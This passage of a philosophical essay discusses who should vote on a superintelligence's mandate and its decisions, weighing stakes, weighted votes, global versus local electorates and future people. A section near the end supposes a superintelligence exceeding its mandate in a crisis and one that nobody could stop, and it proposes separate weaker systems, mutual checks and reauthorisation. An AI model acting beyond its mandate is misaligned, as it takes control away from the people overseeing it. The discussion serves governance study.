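They are less convincing when they claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give more weight to a poor person whom a decision barely affects than to a better-off person whose whole life plan depends on it. The formula depends on the difference the decision makes to each person, so a poor person whom it doesn't affect gets a weight of zero.

A different complaint is that anyone who could measure stakes so precisely would already know the best option and wouldn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that a stake has a size but not a direction. A council may know that a bypass matters a great deal to people along a certain road without knowing whether they want it. This is a fair answer for a council, but it works less well for a superintelligence. To calculate the weight of a farmer's vote, the system needs estimates of how well she would fare with and without the diversion,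 which also tell it which option is better for her. Her vote would add new information only if the system's estimate might be wrong, or if her own view of her life helps determine what is good for her. (Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that many theories of justice accept the latter.)

### What becomes of political equality

Even accurate weights might be politically impossible. Warren finds the argument for them compelling as a matter of social justice, but expects citizens to take unequal votes to mean that some people are worth more than others. He also fears that weighted votes would weaken support for the welfare state by taking power from the people who pay for it. He would keep votes equal and give people with more at stake other ways to have more say, such as joining a parent-teacher association if they have children at the school. Similar participation would not protect the farmers,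 who could speak at every public meeting about the river and still lose the vote.

Goodin suggests in a later chapter that equal votes can approximate votes proportional to stakes. When people elect a representative who will decide on schools, roads, taxes and hospitals, each has more at stake in some matters than in others, and with luck these differences roughly balance out. This doesn't work for a single-purpose body such as a water board. The farmers have far more at stake in the river than anyone else, and the board makes no decisions on other matters that could offset the difference.

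Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed another way to keep people equal, which Angell and Huseby call the "equal quantum" criterion. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. This reduces exaggeration, because putting more votes into one question leaves fewer for others. If everyone had 100 points a year and the farmers spent all of theirs on the river, they would have a million points. The outsiders could match this by spending an average of 1/8,000 of a point each. The result would depend on how many of them thought cheaper food was worth even that much.

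Angell and Huseby object that giving everyone the same number of points can leave people with unequal control over their own lives. A farmer who also needs a new hospital and is fighting a deportation order has to divide her points among the river, the hospital and the deportation order, while someone with a settled life can put all their points into one minor grievance. On Angell and Huseby's view, the farmer's other problems would not reduce her say over the river.

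### Whether extra voters do any harm

Goodin argues that over-inclusion, giving a say to people with little or nothing at stake in a decision, does no harm, although everything so far has assumed that it matters. According to Lagerspetz, Goodin reasons that people with no interest in a question will vote at random, so if there are two options, about half of them will choose each. Their votes cancel out, and the people with something at stake determine the result.

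Lagerspetz tests this with 1,000 affected people and a million unaffected ones. Random votes cancel out on average but hardly ever exactly. If *n* people each vote by tossing a fair coin, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of √*n* votes. For a million people that is 1,000 votes, as many as the whole affected group has. If all 1,000 affected people vote the same way, they win only about 84 per cent of the time. If they divide 600 to 400, their majority wins only about 58 per cent of the time. With 8 billion random voters, the standard deviation is about 89,000, and 10,000 farmers who all voted together would win about 54 per cent of the time.

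The assumption that unaffected people vote at random matters even more. Suppose one per cent of the million, or 10,000 people, vote together against the affected group, while the rest vote at random. The affected group then starts 9,000 votes behind, about nine standard deviations, and will almost always lose. An opposing bloc of just one person in a thousand is enough to cancel the affected group's votes.

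Lagerspetz sees no reason to expect random voting. People often base their votes on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices or nosy preferences. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to a religious minority and the question is how they may bury their dead. The other million have nothing to gain or lose, but many may still have firm opinions. Those opinions won't cancel out, because neighbours tend to share their prejudices. Lagerspetz adds that if Goodin were right, a large country could annex a small one without harming anybody, provided the new citizens had equal votes. In practice, their ability to govern themselves would depend on what the majority happened to want.

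Whelan expected unaffected people not to vote, which is more plausible than random voting, since few people would go to the polls just to make an arbitrary choice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that low turnout among people with small stakes can give equal votes much the same result as weighted ones. But low turnout only weakly protects a very small group in a very large electorate. If all 10,000 farmers voted to keep the river, they would still lose if just over 10,000 outsiders, about one in 800,000, voted to divert it.

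Magaña (2023), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory: A Methodological Approach*, argues that even if excluding affected people wrongs them, it takes a further argument to show that including unaffected people also wrongs the affected. Lagerspetz argues that affected people no longer control their own fate if the unaffected can outvote them. Magaña also warns against relying on intuitions about whom to exclude, because such intuitions have been disastrously wrong in the past. This warning has less force when the excluded people have nothing at stake, but whoever decides who can vote may be mistaken about that.

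### The unaffected as judges

Some people think the unaffected should take part because they have nothing to gain. Frazer, in *Including the Unaffected*, distinguishes artificial impartiality, where a person tries to set aside their stake in the result and may fail, from natural impartiality, where a person has no interests at stake and no prior preference about the result. Courts already rely on natural impartiality when they choose jurors with no connection to either party, and Frazer asks why legislatures should not do the same.

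He also points out that democracies already include plenty of unaffected voters, such as people who never drive but help to set the parking rules. To show that including unaffected voters need not be undemocratic, he imagines two countries that agree to swap electorates, so that each makes policy for the other. The people of both would still rule and be ruled equally. Frazer doubts that anyone should do this, partly because the people who know most about each country's problems would have no say in its policies.

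The argument supports including outsiders only by invitation, since Frazer requires that the affected people consent. Frazer also requires that anyone who decides for others be equally subject to decisions that others make. These conditions would answer much of Lagerspetz's complaint, since the religious minority would be unlikely to invite its hostile neighbours to rule on its funerals. Another problem is that impartial judges have little reason to learn about a dispute that doesn't concern them. Courts deal with this by presenting them with evidence, and Frazer suggests that better pay for jurors might also help.

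The river affects everyone in the world, as either a farmer there or a buyer of slightly cheaper food, but a jury of a few hundred outsiders would be almost unaffected. Each juror would have only 0.01 units at stake, which gives her a very weak claim to a vote but is also hardly enough to bias her. After hearing several days of evidence, she might judge the matter better than either the farmers or the 8 billion people who save a little on food.

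People could consent to the judgment of a superintelligence with no interest in the river, which might seem an even better judge. But it is hard to see how it could satisfy Frazer's condition of reciprocity, because it would not have to live with the results of its decisions as the farmers would. Neither kind of judge could settle whose view of justice should determine the value of *f*.

### Stakes in the mandate

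No plausible threshold would exclude many people from a vote on whether to build a superintelligence that would run energy, trade, medical research and the climate, or from a vote on its mandate. Either decision could determine whether a person has an income, gets treatment for cancer or lives through a war. A threshold can exclude nearly everyone from votes on the system's later acts, as it does in the river case.

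People might still have unequal stakes in the mandate. A 20-year-old may live under it for 60 years and an 85-year-old for only five. Someone on a low-lying island has more to lose from a bad climate policy than someone in the hills. Proportional weighting would keep all of these people in the demos but give some of them many more votes than others.

Christiano distinguishes two ways of measuring stakes, which would give different results here. A person's *ex ante* stakes are how far an arrangement could advance her legitimate interests, regardless of how resources are distributed. Her actual stakes also depend on her alternatives, so a poor person who badly needs an agreement has more at stake than a rich one who can do without it. He argues that people have equal *ex ante* stakes in a society's whole system of voluntary exchange, because it involves nearly all their fundamental interests.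 A mandate covering most of the economy would also involve nearly all of them, which is a fairly good argument for giving people equal votes on it. The argument is much weaker for a mandate that covers only rivers.

Weighting votes by actual stakes would probably give more votes to the poor. But somebody would first have to measure the stakes of 8 billion people, and if the superintelligence did this, it would influence the choice of its own mandate.

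Equal votes on a broad mandate would still leave some people exposed. Suppose one clause lets the system divert any river whenever the total gain exceeds the total loss. Everyone has some stake in the clause, but farmers in narrow valleys have far more than people on a plateau. With one vote each, the farmers could be outvoted on the clause that later costs them their land, years before anyone proposes to divert their river.

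## One worldwide mandate and many smaller decisions

Giving a superintelligence the power to divert rivers is a separate decision from diverting a particular river, and the same people need not vote on both. A worldwide vote on the mandate could limit the resources any local project uses and the harm it does to outsiders, and leave each town or valley to choose freely within those limits. If this works, the all-affected principle can require a global demos for the mandate without requiring one for every local decision.

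The agenda step in Goodin's argument seems to rule this out, since it implies that everyone in the world should have a vote even on a town's swimming pool. But the agendas possible for a town depend partly on what other people have already decided.

### Upstream and downstream decisions

The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi builds a reply on this in *How to Diagnose Democratic Deficits in Global Politics* (2017). An "upstream" decision restricts the agenda of later, "downstream" ones. The argument has three steps:

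1. Upstream decisions take options off the agenda of downstream decisions.
2. A shorter agenda affects fewer people.
3. So even if everyone possibly affected must have a say, the group that should decide can be small further downstream.

Step 2 is almost right. Under the repaired reading, a person has a stake in a list of options if she would fare differently under at least two of them. Anyone with a stake in a shortened list also had a stake in the longer one, because it contained the same two options. Shortening a list therefore can't add anyone to the electorate, but it may not remove anyone either. If a vote narrowed the choice of how far to cool the planet from 20 temperatures to two, everyone would still have a stake. An upstream decision shrinks the electorate only if it removes the options that would have affected outsiders.

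Where it does, it also answers the reply that a town's agenda is never closed. If the town has no power to spend money abroad, no vote it holds can give a Peruvian a new roof. Hultin Rosenberg's test of legal authority has a similar result, but it takes the town's authority as given. Here, granting that authority is also a decision, and everyone with a stake in it should have a say.

Koenig-Archibugi studied child labour at levels ranging from global agenda-setting to villages in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. It is a good case because each level leaves less for the next to decide. In 1999, for example, members of the International Labour Organization adopted a convention against the worst forms of child labour. It obliges states to ban hazardous work by children but lets each state list the hazardous jobs, after consulting employers' and workers' organisations. A village council might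 then have to decide only whether to pay for an evening school or for someone to check on the local looms, a choice that matters to hardly anyone outside the village.

At each level, the principle can help identify people who have a stake in the remaining options but no say in choosing between them. The villagers might have full control over the evening school but have had no part in deciding which jobs counted as hazardous, a decision that probably mattered more to them. A small demos for a later decision is therefore acceptable only if the larger demos for the earlier one included the right people. If a few rich countries had written the global rules, a well-run village meeting about the school would not correct that.

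### Changing the powers instead of the voters

Most writing on the boundary problem is only about who should belong to the demos. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, separates three variables. The *domain* is where and to whom a decision applies, the *constituency* is who may take part in making it, and the *scope* is the range of issues that a body may decide. Oxford City Council, for instance, decides on rubbish collection in the city but not on health services, and this is not obviously undemocratic. Ideally, a group decides issues that are properly its own, for the area that it alone inhabits. When the three variables don't match, people can change any of them. Macdonald, in *Democratizing Global 'Bodies Politic'*, similarly argues that theorists should consider how much public power a unit has as well as who belongs to its demos.

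The town whose flood wall would send water into a village has a mismatch of this kind. Giving the villagers a vote would change the constituency, while moving decisions about flood walls to a regional authority would change the town's scope. A state's criminal laws can also apply to foreigners abroad, which is one reason the all-subjected principle can enfranchise so many outsiders. Miller would change the domain in these cases. He thinks states should stop making such laws, except where self-defence requires them, and cooperate with other states against cross-border crime.

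Miller also doubts that a wider vote always helps the people it brings in. The old majority may vote as it did before, or harden its position when the new voters challenge it. In the original example, the villagers could stop the wall because the town was split 520 to 480. If the town had favoured the wall by 700 to 300, the wall's supporters would have won by 700 to 400 even with every villager voting against them, and the village would have flooded. Taking flood walls off the town's agenda would have kept the village dry.

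The political philosopher Ben Saunders turns this approach into a general rule. Individuals may ordinarily run their own lives as long as they don't harm others, and his *Defining the demos* (2012) would limit groups similarly. A demos may impose burdens on its own members but not on outsiders, so the franchise does not have to grow unless harm to outsiders is unavoidable. This view rests on an account of democracy as a people acting together. In a workshop abstract, *GPTW* (2008), Saunders adds that a demos that does harm outsiders presumably owes them compensation. According to the blog's notes, Goodin's 2007 paper ends by proposing a globally agreed body of law that would provide such compensation. But Goodin regarded compensation as an inferior substitute for a vote, whereas Saunders considers it the ideal.

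Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, distinguishes the range of democracy (who gets a vote) from its scope (what they may decide). He thinks the range should ideally be unlimited, but the scope is always limited. A majority may not vote for torture or genocide, because any reason for counting people's votes is also a reason to forbid that. He therefore wants a worldwide vote with limits on what it can decide, while Saunders mostly wants such limits in place of a worldwide vote.

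Limits alone would be enough for the flood wall, but they don't work well for the planet's temperature. Cooling the planet would injure some regions, and letting it warm would injure others, at least if the system's mandate makes it responsible for the climate. Some injury is then unavoidable, so Saunders's exception applies and the case for a wider franchise returns. A ban on injuries also doesn't settle how to share out resources, because a town that gets no tram misses a benefit but isn't injured. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an injury. A worldwide vote on the mandate could settle these questions, so limits on local powers seem to work better as part of a global mandate than as a replacement for it.

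### A tram or a park

Suppose a worldwide vote has approved a mandate for local building projects. Every ten years, each town may take up to 90 million dollars' worth of labour and materials from the world's common pool. No project may lower a shared stream by more than one per cent or extend beyond the town's land. A town with 40,000 voters asks the superintelligence what the town could build, and it proposes four projects.

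| Scheme | Cost | Voters outside the town with much at stake | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram within the town | $90 million | None | Yes |
| Park with a pond | $20 million | None | Yes |
| Park with a boating lake | $35 million | 2,000 villagers, who would lose a fifth of their stream | No |
| Tram to the next town | $150 million | 15,000 people in the next town | No |

If all four schemes were on the list, 57,000 people would have a good claim to vote, even before counting anyone's stake in the pool. The mandate removes the last two schemes, which leaves the 40,000 townspeople to choose between the shorter tram and the park with a pond. They choose the park by 22,000 votes to 18,000. (A more flexible mandate might let the two towns combine their shares and vote together on the longer tram.)

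This mandate still leaves outsiders with a small stake in the vote. The tram would use the town's full 90 million dollars and the park only 20 million. If the town chose the park and the remaining 70 million went back into the pool, each person in the world would gain a little under a cent. The mandate could remove this stake by letting the town keep unspent money for later projects. A fixed share works better than a cap because the town takes the same amount from the pool whatever it chooses.

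The limits on side effects also have to cover their total. If ten towns along a stream each lower it by one per cent, they all obey the rule, but a village at the bottom loses nearly a tenth of its water. The mandate would have to set a limit for the whole stream and divide it among the towns. A complete ban on side effects would rule out almost every project, since even a park changes the traffic on nearby roads. Any workable limit will therefore act rather like a stakes threshold, because it leaves some slightly affected people without a vote on the project. But those people will have had a vote on the limit itself, and a limit on the total prevents many small losses from adding up to a large one.

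### Who decides where the lines fall

The town decides only what the world leaves to it, so one could object that the worldwide body still holds the real power. The world could have set the town's share at 10 million dollars, or kept all decisions about transport for itself. But the all-affected principle supports giving the world that power, because the size of each town's share affects everyone who draws on the pool. A town that set its own share would also be deciding how much was left for Lagos.

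Perry, in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, gives a more general version of this reply. Perry argues that people don't have enough influence over an institution if they have no voice in where its boundaries lie, and that current voters can't decide whether non-voters get a vote. Perry therefore wants a separate democratic procedure for setting boundaries, which may include people who don't take part in ordinary decisions. Perry also argues that people should settle membership, jurisdiction and territory together. A vote on the mandate could do much of this, since it would determine what each town controls and where its control ends.

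The objection is more serious if the worldwide majority dislikes a particular town, for example because of its religion. The majority could leave that town with only trivial decisions, such as the colour of its benches. Requiring the mandate to consist of general rules would help, because a majority that wanted to take trams away from one town would have to take them away from its own towns too. But some general rules, such as one about rivers in narrow valleys, still mainly affect a few people.

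Goodin's limits would protect the townspeople's lives and liberty, but probably not their choice between a tram and a park. In his chapter for the volume edited by Fung and Gray, he bases local control of public matters on the principle of decentralisation, which is much weaker if a superintelligence could plan every tram better than any council. Defenders of local control would then have to persuade a worldwide majority that self-government is worth having anyway. They might well succeed, since nearly all the voters live in places that would lose the same freedom.

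### Whether the lines can move

The worldwide body could also change the lines later. Goodin argues that a sovereign people can't bind its successors, because each generation must be free to make its own laws. A later worldwide vote could therefore take decisions about trams away from towns. On the "possible" reading, this seems to bring the Peruvian farmer back into the town's electorate, because the world might one day decide to send her the tram money.

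However, the town's vote can't send her the money. The only options are a tram and a park, and she would be equally well off with either. Because the lines could be redrawn, she has a claim to vote on whether to redraw them, and she already has that vote as a member of the global demos.

A more practical worry is that the town's vote would hardly be binding if the world could redraw the boundaries whenever it disliked a result. Perry thinks that boundaries should be open to revision, but not too often. Arguments over Brexit, for example, dominated British politics for a long time and put many other issues on hold. But treating a boundary vote as final also causes problems. Many people who voted against Scottish independence in 2014 said they would have voted differently if they had known about Brexit.

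Perry starts from Stuart White's scheme of petition, assembly and referendum. If enough citizens sign a petition, a citizens' assembly considers the proposal and decides what, if anything, to put to a vote. A mandate could adopt this scheme and add a rule that new lines don't apply to projects already under way, so that a town could finish a tram it had started.

A supermajority rule would make changes even rarer, and Goodin thinks such rules are desirable for big decisions such as amending a constitution. But if changing the towns' shares of the pool required two thirds of the world's votes, just over a third could preserve a division that most people thought unfair. It might be better to require a supermajority only for taking powers away from towns, and to let an ordinary majority adjust the shares.

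The boundary between worldwide and local decisions may also move without anyone planning to abolish local control. Rost describes three ways this could happen. Legislatures that see a superintelligence do well may keep giving it more to do, with good reason each time. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, the system may go beyond its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because it worked. Finally, most policy areas overlap, so a system good at spotting connections can usually find a reason to treat a local matter as everyone's business. Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to change, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to judge boundary disputes.

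The European Union already has an advisory procedure for such disputes. National parliaments can object that a proposed European law deals with something states should handle themselves. If the objections represent at least a third of the parliaments' allotted votes, the European Commission must review the proposal but may still go ahead with it. Rost reports that parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because it lacked political support in the Council, where national governments vote. A town that objected to a superintelligence's interpretation of the mandate would need a judge whose rulings were binding.

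### A system that could ignore its limits

Rost argues that a formal power to override a superintelligence doesn't meet the republican standard of freedom if people couldn't use it in practice. So even with a binding ruling, the farmer in Peru would remain exposed to a system that nobody could stop, however carefully the world had limited its local projects.

But she is equally exposed whether the town chooses the tram or the park, so a vote on that choice would not protect her. As with the irrigation system, her exposure gives her a claim to a say in whether anyone should run the superintelligence at all. The objection therefore strengthens the case for a global demos on that earlier question, but gives no reason to enlarge the town's electorate.

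Dividing the decisions could also reduce her exposure somewhat. A town doesn't need a superintelligence to compare a tram with a park. The mandate could require local projects to be planned by weaker, separate systems that have no access to the machinery that manages the climate or world trade. If the town's planning system broke its limits, it could then do little harm in Peru. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems might check one another, and says people should have to reauthorise any such system periodically.

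Reauthorisation works only if people can enforce the result. Roman dictators could serve for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days, once he had dealt with the crisis. Rost attributes this arrangement's success partly to the consequences a dictator would have faced for staying on. A superintelligence might face no such consequences. This problem remains whether decisions are split between a global demos and thousands of local ones or everyone votes on everything, including local trams.

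### How much collapses into one demos

If every decision required a worldwide vote, a single global demos would replace all smaller electorates. The upstream vote can limit this to the mandate and to acts that reach everyone, such as cooling the planet. The global demos can rule out some of a town's options and still leave the town to choose among the rest by itself.

The town could still lose its say in another way, if the worldwide electorate tightened the limits until only the park satisfied them. With only one option left, nobody would have a stake in the decision under the repaired reading, so the demos for that decision would be empty. The worldwide electorate would have decided on the park even though no outsider had gained a vote on it.

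A detailed enough worldwide mandate could settle most local decisions in advance. Governments rarely write rules in such detail, partly because nobody could apply them to every street and stream, but a superintelligence might be able to. Voters who want towns to keep making real choices would have to deliberately leave some options open, including some they think are worse.

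## Whether being affected earns a vote at all

Dividing decisions between the world and its towns still assumes that being affected by a decision entitles a person to vote on it. Some critics agree that a decision can matter enormously to people, but deny that this alone entitles them to a vote. If they are right, a superintelligence could affect everyone on earth without that alone entitling everyone to vote on its mandate.

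### Rejected suitors and a bet on a wedding

In the philosopher Robert Nozick's best-known counterexample, four men want to marry Mary. Her choice will change all their lives, yet she doesn't owe any of them a vote on it. None of the limits on the all-affected principle discussed so far would exclude them, because the effects on them are actual, foreseeable and large. Weighting votes by stakes could make things worse. If all four would be miserable unless she married one of them, they might together have more at stake than she does, and could outvote her on whether to marry at all.

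A bet raises a similar problem. Suppose a man bets his brother £500 that Mary will accept her suitor John. He will lose £500 if she refuses, but he plainly has no right to help decide her answer. If such stakes counted, anyone could get a vote on any decision by betting on it. A defender of the principle could exclude stakes that people create for themselves, but this would also exclude a family that moves to a village after the town upstream has started planning a flood wall. That family still seems to deserve a say. The rule also wouldn't exclude the suitors, who didn't choose to fall in love.

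The usual reply, which Goodin also makes, is that Mary's right to choose her own husband means the matter shouldn't be put to a vote. The political philosopher Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide*, thinks this reply doesn't go far enough. She considers a university that is hiring an assistant professor. The candidates have a great deal at stake, but it would be absurd to let them vote, and the university's right to choose its own staff can explain why. But that right doesn't settle who within the university should decide. The whole department could vote, or a committee could choose, with or without outside experts. All of these seem acceptable, and the best choice may depend on how badly the department is divided. The all-affected principle straightforwardly supports only a vote of the whole department. A defender can answer that the department may delegate the choice to a committee, so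 its members have their say when they delegate. This answer works for many committees, but not for one that the head of department appoints alone.

Marriage is a poor model for a superintelligence's mandate. Mary's right protects her control over her own life, and each rejected suitor keeps control of his and can propose to somebody else. A company that set the mandate by itself would be controlling other people's lives, and those people would have no alternative. Even a marriage looks less private when it affects how other people are governed. In 1553 a deputation from the House of Commons asked Queen Mary I of England to marry an Englishman rather than Philip of Spain. She rebuked them and married Philip the next year. Few people now would object to the Commons raising the matter, though many would still deny them a vote on it.

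### Being weighed, being heard and voting

The Commons were asking the queen to hear them, which is less than a vote but more than having her weigh their interests. A decision-maker can weigh a person's interests without speaking to her. To be heard, she must be able to put her case and get an answer. An equal vote makes her choice count for as much as anyone else's, even if the people in charge think she is mistaken.

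Valentini thinks affected interests matter more to how people should make a decision than to who should make it. Someone deciding whom to marry should be sensitive to the feelings of the people she turns down, and a small hiring committee should consider the interests of the rest of the department. There are exceptions even to this, since the committee should treat the candidates fairly but should not give the job to whoever needs it most.

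People may need more from a superintelligence than skill at weighing their interests, even if it is extremely good at that. Andreas Bengtson's 2020 dissertation, also called *Who Should Decide*, discusses a case from the philosopher Daniel Groll that suggests this. Bob needs an operation but doesn't want it. One doctor treats his refusal as one consideration among many about what would be good for him. Another treats it as settling the matter. Both may end up leaving Bob alone, but the first doctor does so only because she thinks it best on balance, so she respects his interests but not his will.

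Suppose a superintelligence works out that 1,000 islanders would each be ten units better off on the mainland. If it only weighs their interests, it moves them. If it hears them first, it may learn how much their burial ground means to them, lower its estimate to six units, and move them anyway. If it has to obey a vote of the islanders, they can stay. (An equal vote among eight billion people would not protect them in the same way, which is a reason to leave such decisions to the island.)

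David Owen defends something close to a right to be heard. In *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, he rejects Nozick's dismissal of the principle's intuitive appeal, but argues that the two main arguments for the principle don't establish a right to vote. One starts from people's interlinked interests, as Goodin's does, and the other from the idea of tracking power. Owen thinks they show only that decision-makers have a duty to justify their decisions to the people affected.

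This duty could be demanding. The Swedish government would have had to give the people of Copenhagen reasons for building a nuclear plant across the water, and not just reasons that satisfied Swedes. But somebody has to judge whether a justification is good enough, and the duty protects people very little if the decision-maker is the judge. When a government is deciding, a court can judge its justification. A superintelligence could probably produce a persuasive justification for almost anything, so people would need a way to refuse even when they couldn't find the flaw in its argument, and a vote would give them one.

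Owen does give affected people a part in deciding whether to set up a political community. He divides the boundary problem into two stages. In the first, everyone affected belongs to a "pre-political" demos, which makes that decision. Once the community exists, the people subject to its authority make up its demos. Putting a superintelligence in charge of the world's affairs looks very much like setting up a new political community, so on this view everyone should help decide whether to do it. If the system then made rules for everyone, everyone would also belong to the second demos. Owen's objection would still matter for a system that changed the world's weather without giving anybody orders. The people it affected could demand a justification, but not a vote on each change.

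### Inequality and exclusion

Other people's choices affect everyone all the time, and usually nobody thinks this is wrong. In *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, Miklosi (2012) objects that advocates of global democracy don't properly specify what the wrong is supposed to be. Where something does seem wrong, Miklosi argues, inequality fully explains why, and exclusion from the decision adds nothing to the explanation.

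Suppose two towns of similar size and wealth each plan their own roads, and each sends some traffic through the other. Neither has a vote on the other's council, but they can bargain as equals. Now suppose one town is a hundred times richer and can send its lorries wherever it likes, while the other can do nothing in return. The second arrangement seems much more objectionable, even though the poorer town has no less say in its neighbour's council than before. The remedy may be to make the towns more equal in power, without merging their electorates.

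This is a plausible account of many disputes between states. It seems less plausible for a superintelligence that consulted nobody, since everyone would be equally powerless and many people would still object. Miklosi could reply that the system, or the few people who wrote its instructions, would have far more power than ordinary people. That seems right, but strengthening one town against another would no longer correct the inequality. If a single system governs everyone and people are to have equal power over it, they must either share control equally or all have none. Miklosi's account would then also support a global demos, though for a different reason.

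Bengtson explores a related view, on which democracy is valuable because it is part of what it means for people in a community to relate to one another as equals. On this view, the demos should consist of people who are socially related in the relevant way, and giving them unequal votes may sometimes be acceptable. A farmer in Peru and a bus driver in Lagos are probably not related in that way now. The case that they are would be stronger if one system set the terms on which they both lived.

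### What a vote is supposed to achieve

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless*, ask why being affected should entitle anyone to a vote. They identify three answers in the literature, namely that a vote lets a person protect her interests, that it makes her self-governing, and that including her maximises total well-being. The answer about protecting interests, for example, takes this form:

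1. If a decision affects a person's interests, she has an opportunity to protect them if and only if she has a part in making it.
2. She is entitled to an opportunity to protect her interests.
3. So she is entitled to a part in making the decision.

The first step is hard to believe for a very large electorate. Suppose eight billion other people are voting on a superintelligence's mandate, and each tosses a coin. The chance that they tie, so that one more vote decides the result, is about √(2/(π*n*)) for *n* other voters, or about 1 in 112,000 here. If each of them is instead 51 per cent likely to vote yes, the chance is a decimal with almost 700,000 zeros after the point. A court with the power to stop harmful acts would protect a person's interests far better than such a vote.

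Self-government is also a weak reason to give every affected person a vote. Bengtson cites the political philosopher Daniel Viehoff, who points out that when a collective decision takes over some part of people's lives, each person gains a very small share of control over everyone else and loses a large share of control over herself. If the whole world voted on working hours, for instance, you would have one eight-billionth of the say over your own. Collective self-government doesn't explain why any particular person must have a vote either, because a group of eight billion governs itself just as well without that person.

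These arguments consider one person at a time, and that seems to be their weakest point. Leaving a single Peruvian farmer off the roll would almost certainly change nothing, but leaving off all the farmers could change a great deal, and there is no good reason to exclude one rather than another. Fairness therefore gives each farmer the same claim to a vote, however little one vote can do. This reply justifies giving the farmers votes, but it somewhat weakens the principle, because their claim now rests in large part on fairness rather than on being affected.

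Viehoff's point also depends on people having some control to lose. It is a good reason not to hold a worldwide vote on working hours if people could otherwise set their own. But no individual has ever controlled the planet's temperature, so nobody would lose such control if the world voted on it. Similarly, if a superintelligence is going to set everyone's working hours anyway, a vote on its instructions can only add to a person's control, though not by much.

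Bengtson argues that the purposes of a vote, whether protecting interests or self-government, don't support Lagerspetz's view that people can claim one only when a decision would harm them. People have an interest in getting benefits as well as in avoiding harms, and they can lose control of their lives to someone who means well. In one example, a group of better-off people bans smoking for the good of the worst-off, who agree that the ban would benefit them. The group still treats the wishes of the worst-off as only one consideration among others, much as Bob's first doctor treated Bob's. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't dismiss people's claims to a say in a superintelligence's mandate by promising to make them all richer.

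### Brexit and the American presidency

Valentini tests the principle against her own experience of two votes in 2016. As an Italian living in the United Kingdom, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the American presidential election. She thought the presidency mattered more. She could escape Brexit by moving, and later moved to Germany, but she doubted that anyone anywhere could escape Donald Trump's presidency. Even so, she felt considerably more aggrieved at having no vote in the referendum. If being affected earned people a vote, she should have felt at least as aggrieved about the presidency.

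She explains the difference partly by feasibility. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas a worldwide vote for the American president would be unworkable in the present system of states. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that she would keep the guarantees of EU citizenship, and the referendum seemed to change the terms of that deal without consulting one of the parties. She allows that Britain was always entitled to leave the EU, so perhaps there was no such deal. She concludes that no single principle settles who should decide, because it depends on the values at stake and on the circumstances. Sometimes democracy will not be the answer, for instance where people are deeply divided and don't trust one another.

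Valentini's feelings about two votes are fairly weak evidence, and she treats them as only provisional. Even if she explains them correctly, her explanation gives little support to excluding people from a vote on a superintelligence's mandate. On her account, Americans did not wrong her by leaving her out because including her was not feasible, but she might still have had a claim to a vote if it had been. Handing the world's affairs to one system would also change the terms on which everybody lives, so everyone would have the complaint she had about Brexit. Her warning about distrust is harder to answer, because a worldwide electorate would be more divided than any that has voted before.

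### Future people

Saunders objects that democracy is about the agency of the people, so only agents can have a vote, yet not everyone with interests is an agent. A newborn baby has interests but can't make political choices. People who don't exist yet are a harder case, because a superintelligence would shape their lives as surely as those of the living and there may be far more of them. Tännsjö sets out the difficulty as an argument against the all-affected principle:

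1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it.
2. Ordinary political decisions affect future people.
3. Future people can't take part in present decisions.
4. So the principle is wrong, or at least utopian.

An obvious way to repair the all-affected principle is to include only the affected people who can take part, as the global demos does. Tännsjö objects that this may create a bias in favour of those people, and that it might be better to include nobody. But some living people have to decide, and there is no obvious reason why a few of them would care more about future generations than all of them would.

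Tännsjö himself denies the second premise, since major decisions change who will be born. He applies this even to careless disposal of nuclear waste, because the people who live with the results centuries from now will owe their existence to it. As long as their lives are worth living, none of them can complain on their own behalf. He still thinks careless disposal would be wrong, but not because it would wrong any particular person.

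But future people may have another kind of complaint. Bengtson imagines a country that requires everyone born after a certain date to spend a year in the army from their 19th birthday, because military discipline will strengthen their characters. The country can override these people's choices without knowing who they will be. A permanent mandate for a superintelligence could do the same to every later generation. The natural remedy is to leave the mandate open to change, so that people can vote on it once they are old enough. Most future people lack agency only temporarily, which is a reason to wait for their votes where possible. Waiting doesn't help with irreversible decisions, such as one that risks human extinction.

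Some theorists would give future people representatives for such decisions. According to Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, Arrhenius suggests "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, under which extra people's well-being adds to the total. This could happen if votes are proportional to stakes and not existing counts as zero. Suppose a policy would lower the well-being of each of the eight billion people now alive by ten units, but would create 100 billion extra people, each with a life worth one unit. The angels would outvote the living by 100 billion to 80 billion, and the policy would go ahead because it produces the larger total.

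The imbalance could become much greater. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that the resources humanity could eventually reach in space might support something like 10³⁵ human lives. If the angels voted on behalf of all these possible people, the living would in effect have no say, and the demos would no longer be a way for them to govern themselves.

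Giving future people weaker powers than a vote seems more sensible. Tännsjö objects to reserving seats in a legislature for posterity, because future people could not hold their representatives to account. This matters less if the representatives can only delay a decision. Bengtson describes a scheme, adapted from the political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli's proposal for future people, in which a third of legislators could delay a bill or demand a referendum on it. A worldwide assembly could give a third of its members that power over any irreversible change to a superintelligence's mandate. The living would then have to hear a case on behalf of future people and weigh their interests, but would keep all the votes.

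Bengtson adapts the scheme for the dead because he thinks the all-affected principle gives them a claim too. Steve Jobs, for instance, received 141 patents after he died, so a later decision about patents could affect his legal position. Saunders's emphasis on agency wouldn't exclude all of the dead, since someone who posts a ballot and dies a week before the election has still made a choice.

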